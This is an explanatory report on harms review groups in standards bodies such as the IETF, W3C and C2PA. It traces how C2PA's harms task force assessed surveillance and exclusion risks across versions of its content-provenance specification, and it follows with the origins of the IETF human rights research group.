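# Harms working groups in technical standards bodies and what they change

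## How standards are written and how to tell whether a harms group changed one

A standards body writes technical specifications, which set out what a product must do to work with products from other makers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the specifications for email and for many of the protocols that move data across the internet. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) covers web pages and browsers, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is best known for Wi-Fi. Some standards bodies are formal institutions, while others are industry consortia, such as the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose specification lets a photo or video carry a signed record of its origin and edits.

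Engineers write standards mainly so that machines can work together, but a specification that does this well can still hurt people. A browser feature can let advertisers follow a reader from site to site, and a digitally signed photo can reveal who took it. Several standards bodies therefore have a group that looks for such harms and tries to get the specification changed. These groups have different names, so this report uses "harms group" for all of them.

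Showing that a harms group changed a standard is harder than showing that the group exists and publishes documents, and it depends on how standards become binding.

### Why companies follow voluntary specifications

In most cases no law requires a company to follow a specification. Companies follow them so that their products work with other companies' products. A phone with a private version of Wi-Fi, for example, could not join anybody's network. Following a specification can also give a company patent licences. Under W3C's process rules (W3C, 2023), participants in a working group commit to royalty-free licences for anyone who builds from the finished text. Some customers insist on products that have passed a conformance programme, which tests products against the specification. In the European Union, a company that follows a harmonised standard (one cited in the EU's Official Journal)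 is also presumed to comply with the law.

Developers follow standards mostly because their products need to work with other products, which puts harms groups at a disadvantage. An email program that garbles its messages quickly draws complaints, but one that leaks the sender's location still exchanges mail normally with other programs.

### From draft to final text

At W3C, a working group staffed largely by engineers from member organisations publishes a Working Draft and revises it as comments come in. Once the group thinks the text is complete and can show that outsiders had a fair chance to review it, W3C's staff can approve it as a Candidate Recommendation. Developers then build it, and the group collects evidence that independent products work together. The finished standard is called a Recommendation. The Advisory Committee, made up of member representatives, used to review the text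 at a stage just before the end, the Proposed Recommendation. W3C abolished that stage on 18 August 2025 (W3C, 2025), and the committee now reviews the text at the Candidate Recommendation stage (Daoust, 2025, *Process 2025*).

An IETF standard starts as an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit and which expires after six months unless someone updates it. A working group takes up the drafts it wants, debates them on a public mailing list and sends those that get through to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, a committee of senior participants, for approval. Approved drafts become RFCs ("Requests for Comments", a name from the series' informal beginnings in 1969). Most drafts never become RFCs. Whitaker, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Thou Shalt Discuss Security*, counted 33,706 separate proposals in the archive, of which 6,831 had become RFCs by early 2019. An RFC never changes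 after publication, so anyone who wants to alter it has to file an erratum or get a new RFC through the same process.

A harms group is more likely to change a standard if it reviews the document early. W3C concedes that working groups are "often reluctant to make substantive changes to a mature document", especially where a change would break existing products. In *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations*, Grover and ten Oever similarly warn IETF reviewers that a review during the last call for comments can still be relevant but is less likely to change much.

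### MUST, SHOULD, MAY and mere advice

Anyone who claims to comply with a standard has to follow its normative text. The rest of the specification (examples, explanations, suggestions) is non-binding guidance, called non-normative text.

*Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines a few capitalised words that many specifications use to mark the strength of a requirement. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD allows an implementer (a company or developer that builds products from the specification) to ignore the item for valid reasons, but only after weighing the consequences. MAY marks an optional item. Leiba's *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* later clarified that only the capitalised forms carry these meanings.

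Suppose a harms group wants a photo-messaging standard to protect people's whereabouts. The working group could write the rule in any of four ways.

| Text in the specification | What an implementer may ignore |
| --- | --- |
| "An app MUST remove location data from a photo before sending it." | Nothing. An app that sends the location does not comply. |
| "An app SHOULD remove location data from a photo before sending it." | The rule, if there is a valid reason and the implementer has weighed the consequences. |
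| "An app MAY remove location data from a photo before sending it." | The rule, for any reason or none. The app must still exchange photos with apps that do remove the data. |
| "Note: location data can show where the sender lives. Developers may wish to remove it." | The whole note. |

Bradner names nobody to check whether an implementer's reason for not following a second-row rule was valid, so in practice implementers judge their own cases. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) reprints such a rule from the email standard, under which mail software SHOULD NOT copy the full list of recipients into a message's headers, since that can expose people on blind copy. According to the same passage, the rule is "often violated in practice, and cannot be enforced", and senders MAY find it helpful to send each blind copy separately.

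A MUST is also hard to get. Bradner reserves it for requirements that products need in order to work together or that limit behaviour with "potential for causing harm", and he tells authors not to use it to impose a method that interoperation does not require. The location rule does not help products work together, so a harms group would have to rely on the wording about harm. An engineer could answer that Bradner's only example is a machine that retransmits data too often, which harms networks. The text supports both this narrow reading and one that includes harm to people.

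Entire documents can be non-normative too. W3C publishes its standards as Recommendations and use cases and good practice as Notes, so a harms group can get a Note published without obliging any browser maker to do anything.

### Who may join and who decides

The IETF is the most open of the bodies. People take part as individuals without having to join, and working groups look for consensus before the steering group decides. At W3C and C2PA, organisations pay to be members and their representatives have the formal say, though W3C also takes comments from the public. Individual experts vote in their own names on many IEEE standards. At CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies that write standards for the EU's AI law, national standards organisations send delegations and cast the votes.

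A harms group would need quite different resources in each kind of standards body. At the IETF, it needs people with the time and technical standing to win an argument on a mailing list. In a consortium, it needs a member willing to sponsor its proposal. In the European bodies, it has to persuade national delegations one at a time.

### What forms a harms group takes

A task force within the C2PA consortium works on harms modelling, a structured listing of who could be hurt by a technology, how, how badly and what would reduce the harm. *C2PA Threat Modeling*, a critique of the consortium's security document on the Shostack + Friends Blog, describes security considerations as covering threats to the system and harms modelling as covering threats *via* the system. A forged signature is therefore a security matter, while harms modelling covers cases where nothing has malfunctioned, such as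 a genuine signature that leads the police to a photographer.

The human rights work around the IETF happens in a research group of its sister organisation, the Internet Research Task Force. The group can study protocols and publish guidelines, but Grover and ten Oever state on its behalf that the guidelines are "not an IETF product" and not a standard. Anyone may use them to review a draft, though they don't oblige the draft's author to reply.

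W3C relies on horizontal review, in which a group that did not write a specification checks it for one concern, such as privacy or accessibility. Before staff let a draft advance, they check the record of review requests and responses, so a working group that skips a review has to explain why. A reviewer whose concern is not resolved can file a formal objection, a recorded protest that W3C must answer before the document can move on. W3C says such disputes rarely reach the Council, the panel that rules on them.

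IEEE instead had a group write an ethics process as a separate standard. Such a group controls its own normative text from the start, but it has no control over the other specifications that IEEE publishes.

### Four tests

Four questions show how far a harms group got.

1. **Did normative text change?** W3C's 2023 rules contain a usable definition. A change affects conformance if it makes a complying product non-compliant, makes a non-compliant product comply, or settles a case that was unclear. Fixing an example does not count. A new SHOULD counts, but for less than a new MUST.
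2. **Does the record show that the group caused the change?** The best evidence is a chain: the group files an issue, the minutes show the working group discussing it, and the version history shows an edit that refers back to it. Open bodies leave such chains lying about in public. A consortium that meets in private may leave outsiders with little more than two versions to compare.
3. **Did the change survive later versions?** A new RFC can replace an old one, and W3C can revise, supersede or rescind a Recommendation.
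4. **Did products follow?** A company can ignore a MUST and, if nobody tests for it, go on claiming compliance. It can also follow a guidance note that binds nobody, so a group that fails the first test may still have had some effect.

Causation is the hardest of these to establish. A browser maker that sells itself on privacy may have wanted the same change as the privacy reviewers and would have pushed it through without them, in which case the record overstates the group's influence. The record can also understate it. An editor who expects an objection may remove a feature before anyone outside sees it, and an engineer who has sat through one bad review may never propose the next harmful idea. In either case the group has changed the standard without leaving an issue, minutes or an edit. A count of documented changes can therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of influence, and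 nobody has a good way to measure the undocumented part.

### The precedent: compulsory Security Considerations

The IETF ran into all of these difficulties with an older requirement, which is that every RFC must have a "Security Considerations" section. The history of that section shows what happens when a standards body makes all its authors write about one concern.

The first such section, in 1990, contained only a statement that the memo did not discuss security. In October 1993 the instructions to RFC authors made the section compulsory, but did so in a single sentence with no advice on what to put there, so authors could use the same stock phrase. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which oversees the internet's technical design, held a workshop in March 1997 whose participants concluded that they could only get rid of the phrase by telling authors what an acceptable analysis looked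 like. In a draft circulated that June, the IAB (1997) explained the theory behind the section, which was that writing it should make the editor reflect on the security issues.

The full guidance came in July 2003, as RFC 3552. Rescorla and Korver accept that a protocol need not resist every attack, but protocol authors must say which attacks are out of scope and why, which ones the protocol stops and which ones it is open to. They must consider a fixed list that includes eavesdropping, replayed messages and an attacker who sits between the two parties. They should also describe the risk that remains once the defences are in place, and they may not assume that a firewall will protect users. The steering group will generally refuse a standards-track protocol without strong authentication. Security reviewers thus had a compulsory section and a steering group prepared to reject protocols, which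 is more than most harms groups have.

Whitaker and colleagues examined 8,437 RFCs for security sections. The share with one rose from 27% before the 1993 rule to 94% after it, and to 99% after the 2003 guidelines. The average section grew from 39 words to 170 and then to 324. The researchers also searched for ten security topics by keyword, and the average section mentioned fewer than one after the rule and 1.3 after the guidelines. They did not count requirements, so the longer sections may contain new MUSTs or only longer warnings, and these figures are not enough to decide the first test.

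They also show how hard the second test is to apply. Nearly all of the rise in the number of sections came in the year before the rule appeared. The rule may have recorded what authors already agreed on, or authors may have known it was coming; Whitaker and colleagues cannot tell which. Length and coverage improved only after publication, which is better evidence that the rule had an effect. Even so, this is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, over years in which the internet was changing fast.

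A compulsory section can also meet the requirement and still miss a security problem. RFC 8342, a 2018 specification for managing network equipment, has a security section of 115 words, about the middle of the range for length. It states that the design has no security impact. Other researchers then showed that the design allowed a denial-of-service attack, because the text never said who should clear out expired rules. Arkko and Farrell (2020), proposing additions to the guidelines, warned that any new advice had to be brief, because IETF participants cannot be expected to spend huge amounts of time on security text. An earlier attempt to replace the 2003 guidelines, Nir and Westerlund's *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (2016), had lapsed within six months.

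In March 2026, a participant on a W3C mailing list raised the more basic objection that requiring a threat analysis seems to assume authors can know every threat while they are still writing the specification. Sporny (2026) replied that nobody was claiming that, and that W3C had for years required the analysis and recorded it in each specification's security and privacy sections. The IETF's guidelines call only for known or foreseeable risks, which seems the sensible standard, though it means the section goes out of date while the protocol is still in use.

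The precedent does well on the third test. The requirement was still in place when Flanagan and Ginoza (2014) restated it in *RFC Style Guide*, and engineers with other concerns are now copying it. *Guidelines for Considering Operations and Management in IETF Specifications* (Claise, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) would make an "Operational Considerations" section compulsory in new protocol documents, and it cites the security section as the parallel. The draft, which the working group has sent to the steering group, gives authors standard wording for when they have nothing new to report. That may be realistic, but the security section also began with such wording.

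Whitaker and colleagues thought it "very difficult (if not impossible)" to find out whether better security sections lead to more secure products. A researcher would need the rate of design flaws and configuration errors for each standard, and would then have to separate the quality of the text from the quality of the programming. They did note that a good specification may go unused. When they wrote, secure extensions to the internet's naming and routing systems had existed for many years, but operators rarely used them.

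## C2PA: the harms assessment of a standard for tracing digital media

C2PA's specification describes how a camera, an editing program or an AI image generator can attach a signed history to a file. The tool writes a series of statements, called assertions, about matters such as who made the file, which device captured it and what edits followed. It gathers them into a block of data called a manifest and signs it with a cryptographic key, which a certificate links to its owner. The manifest also holds a fingerprint of the file's exact bytes (the "hard binding"), which no longer matches if someone alters the picture, or even saves it in another format without visibly changing it. The specification also allows a "soft binding", a watermark or looser fingerprint that software can use to find a lost manifest in an online repository. Companies show the result to the public as Content Credentials.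 A viewer can learn from a valid credential who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the picture is true.

WITNESS, a human rights group that has helped people film abuses for three decades, joined C2PA when the consortium formed in 2021, alongside organizations such as Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Within C2PA, it took up the risk that a record of where footage came from could expose the person who filmed it. Its staff also wrote most of the published accounts of the harms work, so their version needs checking against C2PA's own documents and outside accounts.

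### The task force and the Guiding Principles

*Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, 2025) gives an insider's account of WITNESS's role. WITNESS argued for the creation of C2PA's Threats and Harms Task Force and co-chairs it. The task force models harms and looks for security weaknesses in the specification, and WITNESS leads the work on harms.

WITNESS had already helped to write C2PA's Guiding Principles, and Gregory and a colleague quoted two of them on the organisation's blog in December 2021. Under one, specifications "MUST be reviewed with a critical eye toward potential abuse and misuse". The other requires a review for unintended harms, "threats to human rights, or disproportionate risks to vulnerable groups globally". MUST is a strong word by the usual conventions, but the principles bind the people who draft the specification, not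 the companies that build from it. They also require only a review, so a drafter who reads the findings and changes nothing has complied.

Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory still rate the principles highly. They say that when a proposed feature threatened somebody's rights, WITNESS could point to text that every member had endorsed instead of reopening the argument about whether rights mattered. That is plausible, and written principles help most committees in this way. But they don't name a feature that the principles stopped, so outsiders can't check how often this worked. They concede that such commitments, without enforcement, risk becoming "symbolic rather than substantive".

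### How the task force assessed harm

The task force adapted Microsoft's Harms Modelling Framework and a human rights due diligence process from BSR, an organisation that advises companies on their social impact. It rewrote Microsoft's list of harm types to present privacy and security problems as parts of wider problems of inequality and discrimination, and to cover the people most likely to encounter C2PA in dangerous places, such as citizen journalists and human rights defenders.

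C2PA divides the work into three phases, which overlap and repeat:

- Phase I establishes what the technology is for, who will use it and who will feel its effects without using it.
- Phase II lists the possible harms and rates them.
- Phase III looks for mitigations at three levels: the specification itself, the guidance published with it, and everything else, which includes lobbying governments and paying for tools that poorer users can afford.

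In Phase II the task force rated each harm from Low to High for severity, scale, likelihood, frequency and disproportionate impact on vulnerable groups. Experts from C2PA's member organisations made the ratings internally, drawing on WITNESS's earlier consultations, and the task force then took the results to outside groups. The published method doesn't define the difference between High and Moderate. The ratings are structured opinion, useful for ranking harms against each other but not much use for finer comparisons.

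In the harms document for version 1.4, C2PA described three scenarios: first use by a few large companies, worldwide use, and continuing maintenance. It said that the published ratings reflected only first use. The later edition dropped the scenarios but kept a remark that the level of adoption remains a factor.

Before version 1.0, WITNESS ran feedback sessions with people from civic media, digital rights and activism. It later held regional meetings in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok, as well as online discussions. This is a lot of consultation for a consortium of technology companies, but C2PA has published little that would let a reader trace a row in the assessment's tables to a specific meeting.

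The current list, in C2PA (2024), has 38 harms in four categories.

| Category | Number of harms | An example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denial of consequential services | 10 | Makers of C2PA tools leave out languages with small markets. |
| Infringement on human rights | 17 | Police combine C2PA data with other records to pick out suspects. |
| Erosion of social and democratic structures | 9 | Audiences disbelieve genuine footage because it carries no credentials. |
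| Emotional or psychological distress; physical harm | 2 | Someone attaches credentials to old footage to tie a person to violence. |

C2PA (2024) rates seven harms High on all five scales, and none of them is a surveillance or privacy harm. Five concern people or outlets that the system leaves out or makes look dishonest: people with old devices or restricted internet access, those whose accounts already carry less weight, those whose genuine footage has no credentials, those who must adopt the technology to take part in public life, and small news outlets that fall into a lower tier of trust. The other two are overconfidence in the technical signal and the lack of any way to contest a misleading result. The task force therefore rated exclusion and misplaced trust highest, although surveillance has since drawn more attention.

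### Surveillance, from listing to mitigation

The task force first published its surveillance entry, "Augmented Policing and Surveillance (1)", in December 2021 with version 1.0. The entry describes someone combining C2PA data with other sources to target individuals or groups, or to infer criminal intent from historical records. As evidence, the task force cited the documented harms of facial recognition in policing. In June 2024 it rated the surveillance harm High for severity, scale, frequency and impact on vulnerable groups, and Moderate for likelihood.

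C2PA's 2021 table then lists mitigations at each of the three levels. Those in the specification include anonymous and pseudonymous signing, redaction (removing an assertion from a manifest) and the absence of any C2PA workflow that requires sensitive information. The drafters also preferred to embed assertions in the file, since a viewer's software has to contact a server to fetch one from the cloud. The mitigations in the guidance are for tool makers to let creators opt in, preview what the tool has gathered and decide whether anyone may search for their manifests. Those outside the documents are for C2PA to lobby for laws that avoid misuse and find ways to hold implementers to its principles.

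Most of the measures in the entry depend on people choosing to carry them out. The specification's features allow a tool to do things such as let a photographer sign under a pseudonym, but nothing in the entry requires it to. The user experience advice is also optional, and C2PA acknowledges in its implementation guidance that many of the requirements it gathered are not normative. The entry does not assign the lobbying to anyone in particular or set a date.

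The mitigations also don't fully address the harm. The entry is about what a state can learn by combining many records, but almost all the mitigations concern what a single manifest contains. A photographer could follow all the advice, publish two hundred pictures without her name in any of them, and still be identifiable from the times and devices recorded in their manifests.

### Four versions side by side

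C2PA published mitigation tables with version 1.0 in December 2021 and again in June 2024. The harms document for version 1.4 says its mitigations reflect version 1.0, so its surrounding text is a better guide to what had changed by version 1.4. The newest specification, version 2.4, still uses the June 2024 tables, which are headed "Version 2.0".

| | 1.0 (December 2021) | 1.4 | 2.0 (June 2024) and 2.4 |
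| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymous or pseudonymous signing | A listed mitigation for most privacy harms | Guidance supports it; the task force warns that compliant tools may not follow guidance | Remains as a feature in two rows; elsewhere a rule against explicit personal data replaces it |
| Redaction | Listed, with a warning that a soft-binding search may bring the data back | Same warning | Remains as a feature in the same two rows; same warning |
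| Translation of assertions (localisation) | Promised for a later version | Possible since 1.3 | Possible since 1.3 |
| Self-signed certificates | Listed as help for people who cannot get an ordinary certificate | Allowed, with a warning that viewers may find them less credible | Gone |
| Trust list | C2PA requires no particular list | C2PA requires no particular list | Tools need a place on C2PA's list to sign trusted claims |
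| Who signs | A tool, which may sign on behalf of a person or organisation | The same | Hardware or software only, on its own behalf |

Localisation is the clearest success. In 2021 the task force listed language discrimination in its harms table and wrote that the drafters would add translated assertions after version 1.0. Version 1.3 made them possible, and later versions kept the feature. It is harder to say whether the table caused this, because the tables don't cite an issue, a meeting or a proposer for any change, and companies selling software in dozens of countries had their own reasons to want translation. Translation is also optional, so a tool that offers nothing in Burmese still complies.

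Other promises did not change. In 2021 the task force wrote that C2PA would develop guidance on "minimum viable" implementations for people with older devices, and that similar guidance for independent media was under way. Both sentences appear in the 2024 table with their tenses unchanged, so they are still included with version 2.4.

The 2024 editors replaced a stock paragraph that had listed redaction and anonymous signing together, and both disappeared from most rows. Redaction still exists, though, and *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) mentions it as a working part of the specification. The old paragraph remains in two rows, "Never forgotten", about records that nobody can delete, and one about governments that force AI developers to certify their models through C2PA. The second row was new in 2024, so somebody apparently pasted a mitigation from 1.0 into a harm written for 2.0.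 This may just be careless editing, but an implementer who wants to know whether C2PA still supports anonymous signing will find two different answers in the same document.

In the 1.4 text, the task force warned that states might misuse the system. It later added that they might do so to enable surveillance, "including via legislative approaches".

### The trust list and the end of self-signing

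In a certificate, a company that others trust confirms that a key belongs to a particular owner. Such certificates cost money. Version 1.0 let people sign their own, and the 2021 table listed this as a mitigation for two groups, people without access to ordinary certificates and small independent media. The 1.4 text warned that a self-signed record "may be deemed to be less credible" but still presented self-signing as one of two ways to become a signer. It also reported that C2PA's engineers saw "no technical barriers" to building tools for a wide range of users.

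Since version 2.0, released in January 2024, C2PA has kept a list of the organisations whose certificates it accepts, and a tool needs a certificate from one of them to sign trusted claims. A good argument for the change is that a self-signed manifest can carry any name, so a propagandist can claim to be a newspaper. The June 2024 table includes the trust list among the mitigations for misinformation.

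The task force acknowledged that the new rules "may add barriers to smaller organizations or individuals" who want to sign their own manifests. It also rewrote one of its harm entries. The entry had been about people who lacked certificates, and it now describes niche and open-source tools struggling to get onto the list. It is rated High for likelihood and Moderate for severity.

In 2021, the mitigation listed for small news outlets was that they could sign their own certificates. In 2024, the task force replaced it with a statement that implementations "still need to be added to a C2PA trust list to be valid", which describes an obstacle. The accompanying text is milder. It says that unlisted signers cannot make *trusted* claims, which is different from having no valid ones. This is one of the seven harms that the task force rated High on every scale.

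This change to the normative text went against the interest that the task force had recorded. It could still be justified, because a provenance system full of forged newspapers would hurt small outlets too, a harm the task force had also listed. But the specification included no replacement for self-signing. The table encourages building a diverse set of tools, which somebody else would have to pay for. WITNESS (2022) was already calling for such funding weeks after version 1.0 came out.

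### Human identity leaves the core and comes back

Version 2.0 also removed people and organisations from the signature. Earlier versions let a tool sign "on behalf of" them, but since January 2024 the signer has been the hardware or software itself, so a camera's signature covers only what the camera did. According to the 2024 table, "controlled assertions" can no longer include explicit personally identifiable information.

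C2PA's harms documents present the rule on personal data as a privacy protection and the trust list as a defence against false claims. An engineering argument also supports these choices, although the documents don't make it. A camera can certify what its sensor recorded but can't identify who is holding it, and a standard's claims are easier to keep truthful if they are limited to what machines can check.

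The restriction on personal data in version 2.0 matches what WITNESS had asked for on privacy. Gregory and his colleague wrote in 2021 that such tools should be optional and should "not require identity as their fundamental basis", and 2.0 brought the core specification closer to that. The restriction is the strongest candidate for a binding change in line with the harms work, but there is little evidence that the harms work produced it. The tables assessing 2.0 came out five months after it, and according to the accompanying text the task force "is expected to" consult on the new version, so outside consultation on the biggest redesign in the standard's history was due after its release. WITNESS was in the consortium throughout and may well have argued for the change in meetings. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory had good reason to claim credit for it but don't.

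The redesign also removed a warning from the 1.4 text that governments might issue digital certificates to all their citizens, and that those certificates could help to persecute journalists where the law ties their identities to what they post. The warning had no obvious place once people no longer signed.

Identity soon returned through an optional extension, written by the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), that lets creators attach verified facts about themselves to a C2PA manifest. *C2PA Identity Assertions and the Privacy Risks of Content Credentials*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, lists what such an assertion can cover: social media accounts, checks on government documents, employers, websites and cryptocurrency wallets. The programmer Tim Bray inspected one of his own credentials and found that Adobe had relied on LinkedIn, which had relied on the identity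 company Clear, which had checked his government ID. None of this information is encrypted, so anyone who receives the file can read it.

The extension is meant to let people such as a columnist get credit for their work, but it also means that the rule against personal data covers less than it seems to. The rule applies only to "controlled" assertions, which presumably excludes an extension written by another group. It also covers only "explicit" personal data, so it leaves out anything that identifies a person indirectly. Neither the 2024 tables nor the text around them mentions CAWG. The government-document checks that the 1.4 text described as a concern are possible again, under a specification that the published harms assessment doesn't cover.

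Signing without a name has also become harder to do well. Every C2PA file still needs a certificate-backed signature from the tool that made it, so privacy-preserving credentials in the CAWG layer would hardly give anonymity by themselves, as the cryptographer Paquin points out. He sets out options ranging from pseudonyms to full anonymity. One of them would work with the current specification and its existing handling of keys, and had reached early prototypes by March 2026. The 2021 table had listed anonymous signing as something the specification already offered.

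### An assessment from June 2024

A company that downloads version 2.4 in 2026 gets tables from June 2024, although C2PA promised in its harms document to assess harms continuously and Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory call the assessment an ongoing process.

The 2024 revision did add four harms, all in areas where C2PA had begun to matter in new ways:

- certification schemes so demanding that newcomers cannot join;
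- AI image generators that require a login and then write the user's personal details into the credentials;
- governments that demand C2PA certification of AI models in order to censor what the models produce;
- AI developers who treat the absence of a "do not train" statement as permission to train on a file.

The task force didn't rate any of them. The ratings table from the same month still has 34 entries, so there is no published rating of how likely or severe the login problem is. This omission is unfortunate because AI tools were among the main producers of Content Credentials by 2026.

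### The conformance programme and the missing referee

Once there was a trust list, somebody had to decide who belonged on it. After version 2.0, C2PA concluded that it had to certify products, and it opened a conformance programme in June 2025. The programme was an opportunity for harms work, because a company can ignore guidance much more easily than a test it has to pass.

However, the harms in the tables mostly come from products that follow the specification. For example, software may comply even if it adds its user's name by default and puts the setting in a menu she never opens. WITNESS therefore proposed a separate body to examine implementations that pass the tests but break the law, violate human rights or defeat C2PA's purpose. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory set four conditions for it. Its findings must be able to trigger real consequences, including a recommendation to revoke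 a product's certificate. It must be independent of the implementers, the companies that issue certificates and C2PA. Its members should come from many parts of the world, and it should work under a public charter with a right of appeal.

The trust list would give such a body its power. Under version 1.0, a tool maker who lost a certificate could sign its own, while under 2.0 it would lose its standing as a trusted signer. The rule that shut out small signers could therefore also restrain large ones. It could also harm the people WITNESS wants to protect if a government pressured whoever controlled the list to remove a tool that dissidents use, which is presumably why independence and appeals matter so much in the proposal.

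In June 2025 the proposed scheme to protect people from compliant products was "still under conceptual development", and a year later it seems to have been no further on. WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026), an account of a meeting in Geneva, says that the governance mechanisms the field needs "do not fully exist yet". It quotes Jacobo Castellanos, who leads this work at WITNESS, calling governance innovation perhaps the most powerful lever available and the one that gets the least time. By contrast, C2PA built the scheme that protects the standard's credibility within about eighteen months of version 2.0.

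Two outside studies from 2025 support WITNESS's account that the weak point is in the implementations, where the task force's recommendations are not binding. In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, Kaye and Dixon (2025) examined the framework for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, and found that implementations could override the privacy guidance. They did not review the new conformance programme, so their finding describes the system before certification could have had any effect. *Privacy Vulnerabilities in C2PA Content Provenance Systems* looked at newsrooms and showed how poor set-up could disclose sensitive details about journalists in the field.

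WITNESS has become more cautious over the same period. In 2021 Gregory and his colleague reported that the design had dealt with a significant number of concerns. By 2025 he and Castellanos Rivadeneira thought it too early to tell whether C2PA would give the recommended mitigations any real priority against commercial pressure. Neither statement is neutral, because WITNESS has reason to present its participation as worthwhile and also reason to ask for more. But the later one goes against its interest in looking effective, and C2PA's documents support it.

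### Seven scenarios for 2026

WITNESS published *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* on 8 July 2026. Castellanos was the lead author, and about thirty experts reviewed it. It groups the dangers into regulatory misuse, "architectural capture" and implementation failures, and illustrates them with seven invented scenarios. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) retells several of them.

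In one scenario, a documentary filmmaker uses C2PA software because her distributors insist on it. During installation she enters her name, email address and country. By default the software attaches those details to every file through the CAWG extension, and the setting to turn this off is in an advanced menu. She later films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise, and sends the clip to a press freedom group abroad. She intends to be anonymous, but the file contains her name.

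In another scenario, a human rights organisation films evidence of war crimes and deliberately leaves out its name. But it signs its work openly in safer countries, so anyone can find out which tool it uses. Services that index manifests make the tool's signature searchable. Although no single file identifies the organisation, a hostile state can do so by matching the signature on the anonymous footage to the public archive and adding what it knows about who works in the region.

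The other scenarios include a reporter whom a government traces through an "anti-disinformation" law, a local outlet whose secret partnership with a foreign one is exposed, and an anonymous video maker who is identified. *When AI Transparency Tools Might Endanger Human Rights* (Phillips, 2026) mentions another, in which someone loses the chance to verify online content because the government considers them ideologically unsuitable.

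The war crimes scenario is a detailed version of the 2021 surveillance entry. The task force named aggregation as a harm that year but responded with advice about individual files. Removing people from the signature in 2.0 doesn't help the organisation in the scenario either, because the software's signature exposes it. The filmmaker's case closely matches the unrated 2024 entry on login details, except that her software is an editing program, not an AI generator.

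The report also covers risks to viewers. Checking a credential may make the viewer's device contact a server, which can record who looked at which picture, from where and when. WITNESS objects that the specification has "no consent mechanism, no opt-out, and no disclosure requirements" for this contact. The 2021 table had listed the tracking of viewers through assertions stored in the cloud, with the drafters' preference for embedding assertions as the safeguard. The drafters still prefer embedding, but whether a check stays on the viewer's own device depends on the implementation.

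WITNESS hasn't claimed that any of these scenarios has happened. They show that a harm is possible under the current specification, which is what a harms group needs to show to argue for a change, but not how often it will occur. Credentials are also still rare. In July 2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a tracking page run by the news industry's standards body, reported 15 manifests in 6,845 sampled images, or 0.22%, up from 0.09% in May. Castellanos and Santos (2026) also write in *Do We Need a Right to Reality?* that most content carries no provenance data. This rarity means fewer people are at risk, but it also makes each of them easier to find. The organisation in the war crimes scenario couldn't hide among the users of one tool in one region because there were too few of them.

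### What EU marking rules do to an opt-in standard

The most common reassurance in the task force's tables is that C2PA is "open, global and opt in", so anyone who fears exposure can choose not to use it. This argument was fairly good in 2021, when hardly anyone used the standard.

The European Union has since weakened users' choice over whether their files carry a record. Transparency rules in its AI Act, which took effect at the beginning of August 2026, require providers of AI systems to mark the images, video, audio and text those systems generate in a way that software can detect, whether or not the user wants a record. The Act doesn't require C2PA by name, and the mark has to show only that AI made the content, not who used the system. But Techdirt describes C2PA as the standard that most companies are adopting for images and video, so in practice the rules give AI companies a reason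 to build credentials into widely used tools.

WITNESS supports AI transparency rules in general and, according to Techdirt, worked on the EU's code of practice for them, but it worries about what such a mandate would enable. A government could go further and require journalists to register their identity with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials. WITNESS says in its report that this would not require changing the specification, because a mandatory identity assertion is a legitimate use of the standard in some settings. It thinks a well-meaning regulator who doesn't understand what information C2PA carries is a more likely near-term danger than a hostile one.

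A contract, not a law, constrained the filmmaker in the scenario, and pressure from distributors, employers or platforms can remove a person's choice just as effectively. The task force anticipated this in 2021, when it listed "forced association", meaning that people might have to use the technology to take part in society. It responded that it didn't expect products with a broad user base, such as certain social media platforms, to require C2PA data, and that future guidance should cover a stage of wide adoption. Both statements are still in the tables that ship with version 2.4.

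## IETF: human rights guidelines for internet protocols

The group that studies human rights around the IETF belongs to its sister organisation, the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), whereas C2PA's harms task force works inside the consortium that owns the specification. The IETF and IRTF meet together, share the RFC series and have many participants in common, but IRTF research groups look at longer-term questions and can publish only informational or experimental documents. These documents also get RFC numbers, so a newcomer can easily mistake them for standards. The IRTF's *HRPC @ IETF 126 Vienna* (2026), the slides for a recent meeting of the human rights group, includes a reminder that the IRTF "is not a standards development organisation".

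The Human Rights Protocol Considerations (HRPC) Research Group has little formal power. Its members can comment on a draft like anyone else, but they can't hold it up.

### How the group began

In November 2014, two advocates, Joana Varon and Niels ten Oever, took a research proposal to the IETF's security advisory group in Honolulu. They wanted to study how protocols affect freedom of expression and association. As Varon and ten Oever (2015) recount in *Human Rights at the IETF*, engineer Dan Harkins objected that the study would "likely politicize protocols", which he wanted to keep as nonpolitical as possible. Another participant replied that engineers had to stop pretending technology was not political, and part of the room applauded. Varon and ten Oever argued that the research would reduce the politics, since the IETF could work out its position calmly instead of improvising after each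 new scandal.

Some of the criticism improved the project. Alissa Cooper, who helped write the IETF's privacy guidelines, and John Levine both advised the presenters to pick a few specific rights. Richard Barnes warned that engineers might resent having their technical documents read as political statements, and suggested using the documents to learn about the community that wrote them. The presenters kept to expression and association and planned interviews with engineers for the next meeting. On 30 November 2015 the IRTF's chair announced the new group (Eggert 2015, *New Research Group chartered*).

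### RFC 8280: from protocol properties to rights

The group published its first results in October 2017 as RFC 8280, *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations* (ten Oever and Cath, 2017). At the time, ten Oever worked for ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression organisation, and Corinne Cath was at the Oxford Internet Institute. The group asked how protocols can help or restrict human rights, and whether guidelines could lead engineers to better-informed decisions.

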